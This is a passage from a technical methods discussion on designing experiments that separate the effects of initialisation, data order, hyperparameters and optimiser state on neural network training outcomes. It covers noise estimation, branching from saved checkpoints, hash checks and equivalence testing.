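The second run of each combination is there because an interaction and hardware noise look the same in a single run. Suppose the average effects of an initialisation and an order predict a score of 70, but the run scores 80. If a second run of the same combination also scores about 80, the extra ten points belong to the combination. If it scores 60, they were probably noise. Over all combinations,

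noise variance ≈ average of (first score − second score)² / 2

Averaging two runs halves this noise variance, so the experimenter subtracts the remaining half from the apparent variance of the interaction.

*Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (Sengupta, 2026) shows how inaccurate a noise estimate can be without repeated runs. The study tested five changes to a small language model in 16 combinations. One run of each gave 16 scores from which to estimate 16 effects, leaving no data to measure noise. A standard workaround, which assumes that most effects are close to zero, put the standard deviation between runs at about 0.020 units of loss. Repeating the combinations with a second seed gave 0.0036. By the first estimate, only three of the five changes had a detectable effect; by the second, a fourth did too, as did several small interactions. The second seed also changed the starting weights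 and the data, so the study measured more than hardware noise, but repeated runs can be used to estimate hardware noise in the same way.

In fully deterministic mode, the second run of each combination would be an exact copy of the first and add no information. The laboratory should therefore either use the ordinary mode for these 64 runs or multiply one starting weight by 1.001 in the second run of each combination.

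For prediction disagreement, the experimenter compares networks in pairs. Each setting has 32 networks, which form 496 pairs:

| What the two networks share | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Initialisation and order | 16 |
| Initialisation only | 96 |
| Order only | 96 |
| Neither | 288 |

If pairs with the same initialisation disagree less than pairs that share nothing, the starting weights have affected the predictions. Because the pairs overlap, 96 pairs are much weaker evidence than 96 independent comparisons.

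Four initialisations are enough to detect a large effect but not to measure it precisely. If initialisation effects follow a normal distribution, the 95% confidence interval for their standard deviation runs from 0.6 to 3.7 times the value estimated from four initialisations. Using five initialisations and five orders would raise the number of runs to 100. Neither design would reliably detect a rare cluster of unusual networks.

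### A temporary setting and a reversed curriculum

In the 64 runs of the main experiment, the higher learning rate lasts throughout training. Eight further runs use it only for the first tenth of training and then return to the standard rate. They cover four combinations of initialisation and order, twice each, so they can be compared with runs from the main experiment that had the same starting weights, data and number of steps. If their average scores match those of the standard runs, the early setting had no detectable effect on the outcome. If the scores differ consistently, there is hysteresis. Differences in individual predictions show hysteresis only if they exceed the differences between two runs of the same combination, because any early change alters individual predictions in an unstable network.

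The next 16 runs test the order of stages. For each of the four initialisations, two networks train on dataset A and then B, and two train on B and then A. All four then go through the same final phase with identical batches. The two networks with the same stage order have different shuffles within the stages, which supplies the control that Mutlu's experiment with digits lacked. Saving copies of the networks at several points in the final phase shows whether the difference between the two orders is fading.

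### Optimiser state as a hidden carrier of history

Two networks can have identical weights, receive the same batch and still take different steps, because the optimiser remembers different earlier gradients. The survey by Sevetlidis and Pavlidis builds a formal definition on cases like this. A training procedure has memory at a given step if

P(next change in weights | current weights, current batch, history) ≠ P(next change in weights | current weights, current batch)

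Training has memory in this sense if knowing its history helps to predict the next step even when the weights and the batch are already known. With momentum of 0.99, for example, a gradient's contribution takes about 69 steps to halve, so it affects many later steps. If the "current state" also includes the optimiser's averages and every other stored quantity, the memory disappears by definition. Whether training has memory therefore depends on what the experimenter records as the state.

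Training memory in this sense differs from path dependence. The one-weight model with two basins has no memory, because its current weight alone determines the next step, but its final weight depends on its initial weight. A run with momentum has memory even if every possible run ends at the same point. Sevetlidis and Pavlidis also list the path through weight space as a source of memory, but under their formula it does not count as a source when it affects the next step only through the current weights.

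A separate experiment in *Process-Tensor Tomography of SGD* (Sevetlidis and Pavlidis, 2026) measured the effect of optimiser state directly. The experimenters trained two copies of a partly trained image classifier for a few steps on the same images, with different random alterations for each copy. They then either kept or reset the optimiser's averages, gave both copies a few steps of identical training, and measured whether the gap between the copies' predictions grew or shrank during those identical steps.

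Resetting the optimiser's averages switched the gap between the copies from growing to shrinking, or the reverse, in 14 of 50 combinations of dataset, network and settings. No measurable gap arose when the copies did not differ in the first part. The gap still grew significantly in 22 of the 50 combinations after a reset, so optimiser state is only part of the explanation. Each part lasted at most six steps, so we can infer little about finished networks from these results.

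In the experiment with reversed stages, the simplest precaution is to reset the optimiser in all runs when the common final phase begins. Without a reset, that phase should last many half-lives of the optimiser's moving averages. Ten half-lives reduce a gradient's weight to 0.1% of its initial value, which takes about 690 steps at a decay rate of 0.99 and about 6,900 at 0.999.

### Branching to date the commitment

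Sevetlidis and Pavlidis propose a general procedure called branch-and-hold for tracing an effect to one source:

1. Train a network to a chosen step and save everything that could carry history, including weights, optimiser averages and the position in the data.
2. Record the next W batches and their random alterations.
3. Make two copies of the saved state and change one thing in one of them, for example by resetting the optimiser.
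4. Train both copies on the recorded batches and compare their predictions on a fixed set of inputs. This gives the early effect.
5. Let both copies finish training normally and compare them again. This gives the final effect.
6. Repeat with other seeds and average the differences.

The window W should match the lifetime of the source. For momentum of 0.99, a suggested window is one to two half-lives, or roughly 70 to 140 steps. To test training order, the experimenter gives one copy the recorded batches in a new sequence. A full epoch is a sensible window for this test.

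The two copies may receive different batches after the window closes. This doesn't matter if the experimenter wants to know whether a change raises or lowers accuracy on average. But different batches would produce some disagreement between the copies even without the change, so the final disagreement is hard to interpret. To find out when a run's outcome becomes fixed, it is better to keep everything after the change identical until the end of training, as Kwok and colleagues do.

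The laboratory can do this with four deterministic parent runs, one of which it already has from the noise-floor test. It saves each parent's full state at the start and after 0.5%, 2%, 10% and 50% of training. From each saved state it trains one copy with a single nudge of 0.01% of the initial weight scale and another with a new order for all the remaining data. It doesn't need an unchanged copy, which would only reproduce the parent. Later branches need less training, so the 40 copies take about as much compute as 35 full runs, and the three extra parents bring the total to about 38 full runs.

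The run has committed with respect to a type of change once that change no longer produces a loss barrier between the copy and its parent. Prediction disagreement may take longer to settle, as it did in the branching experiments above, so the laboratory should plot both measures against branching time.

### What each kind of dependence would look like

The next table shows the pattern to expect if only one cause matters, and the pattern to expect if early training is so unstable that every small cause has the same effect.

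| What matters | 64 runs | Temporary setting | Reversed stages, after the common phase | Branches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initialisation alone | Networks with the same starting weights agree, whatever their order | No lasting shift | No more difference than between networks with the same stage order | Neither a nudge nor a new order has much effect |
| Order alone | Networks with the same order agree, whatever their starting weights | No lasting shift | Extra difference, if stage order matters as well as shuffling | A new order changes the result, a nudge does not |
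| Hyperparameters alone | Networks with the same setting agree | Lasting shift only if past settings matter | No extra difference | Neither has much effect |
| Early instability | Two runs of one combination disagree as much as any other pair | Predictions change, average scores do not | No extra difference | Any change matters early, and few matter late |

Real results will often mix these patterns, and the mixture can change with the length of training. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, Jordan (2023) used separate seeds for the starting weights, data order and image alterations of a small classifier. After one epoch, varying any one of them produced 25–40% less variance in accuracy than varying all three. After 64 epochs, varying only the starting weights gave a standard deviation of 0.158 percentage points, against 0.160 for all three, a difference that was not significant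 even with 4,000 runs of each kind. In short training, pairs of runs that differed only by a small change to one weight disagreed on 7.0–7.5% of predictions, compared with about 8.5% for pairs with different seeds. This gap also almost vanished in long training.

If the 64 runs show the pattern of early instability, more runs of the same kind will not reveal which cause is responsible, because changing any one of them is enough to change the outcome. The laboratory can still test what matters after the unstable period by taking one network that has passed it and training copies with every combination of several new orders and settings. The results will apply only to training after the point where the copies were made.

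### Keeping the comparison honest

Every run should record a hash of its starting weights and another of its data order. The 64-run experiment should contain exactly four weight hashes and four order hashes, with 16 runs sharing each. Order hashes would have immediately shown that the runs in *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* shared a data order, a problem that one added line of code would have fixed.

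The program should hash the weights just before the first gradient, then confirm after the first step that networks with different initialisations still differ. Checking only the files saved at step 0 would have missed the labelling error in the PolyPythias models. Published checkpoints should also be hashed. *Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) describes a hash check which showed that public Pythia-2.8B checkpoints with different labels contained identical weights.

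A changed setting can make a network learn faster, so two networks compared after the same number of steps may differ only in how far training has progressed. They can instead be compared when they first reach the same loss, but they will then have trained for different lengths of time, so it is best to report both comparisons. Equal loss doesn't guarantee equal ability. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports that models with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens, varied substantially on benchmarks across seeds even when the data order was fixed, and describes perplexity, a measure derived from the loss, as an unreliable guide to capability.

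The laboratory should also choose its off-distribution tests before it sees any results. With 20 independent tests and the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. But a single test is not enough, because networks that do well on one kind of unfamiliar input may not do well on another. Across 1,000 ImageNet classifiers, Jordan found practically no relationship between accuracy on drawings and accuracy on ObjectNet's photographs of objects in unusual settings (R² = 0.001), although accuracy on each varied more than chance would explain. Two or three dissimilar tests, with one named in advance as the main outcome, would be a reasonable compromise.

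In several rows of the table, the predicted result is no difference. A non-significant result is weak evidence for such a prediction, because a small experiment can easily miss a real effect. Sevetlidis and Pavlidis recommend an equivalence test. The experimenter first sets a margin, the largest difference that would not matter in practice, and claims equivalence only if the whole 90% confidence interval lies inside it. This is equivalent to two one-sided tests at the 5% level. Suppose eight paired runs differ in accuracy by 0.05 points on average, with a standard error of 0.04, so that the interval runs from −0.03 to 0.13. With a margin of 0.2 points the two conditions count as equivalent, but with a margin of 0.1 the result is inconclusive. Repeated runs of the same combination should be averaged before the test, because they are not fully independent evidence and would otherwise be counted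 as if they were.

For prediction disagreement, the margin should instead apply to the excess over the noise floor, because disagreement will not be zero even when nothing important has changed.

The experiments should also allow for an inconclusive result from the start. Xun fixed the decision rules before collecting the main data, including a rule for calling a result indeterminate. The results for both main hypotheses were indeterminate, and Xun reported this without adjusting the thresholds.

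### Larger models

Few laboratories could afford 132 runs of a large language model. The 3-billion-parameter experiments in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* used about 1.07 trillion tokens, so the researchers repeated only the configuration on which their conclusions relied most. They used three seeds and, for each seed, compared a model trained with the artificial data to one trained without it. This pairing removes seed effects common to both models, but three pairs leave much uncertainty. On a test of recalling text word for word, the artificial data helped with two seeds and slightly hurt with the third, so a single pair could have shown either a benefit or a slight harm.

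Training a balanced selection of combinations takes fewer runs than training the full set. Sengupta trained 16 of the 32 possible combinations of five changes, but could not then distinguish the joint effect of any two changes from the joint effect of the other three. Repeating the runs does not remove this ambiguity. In a study of path dependence, the saving would not be worth the ambiguity, because the interaction between initialisation and order may be the largest part of the variation.

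Branching late in training is a better way to save compute. A copy that splits off after 90% of training needs a tenth of the compute of a full run, so ten copies need as much as one new model. Late branches can test the order of the last stages of data or a late change of hyperparameters, but testing initialisation requires complete runs, and most laboratories have the compute for enough of those only with small models.
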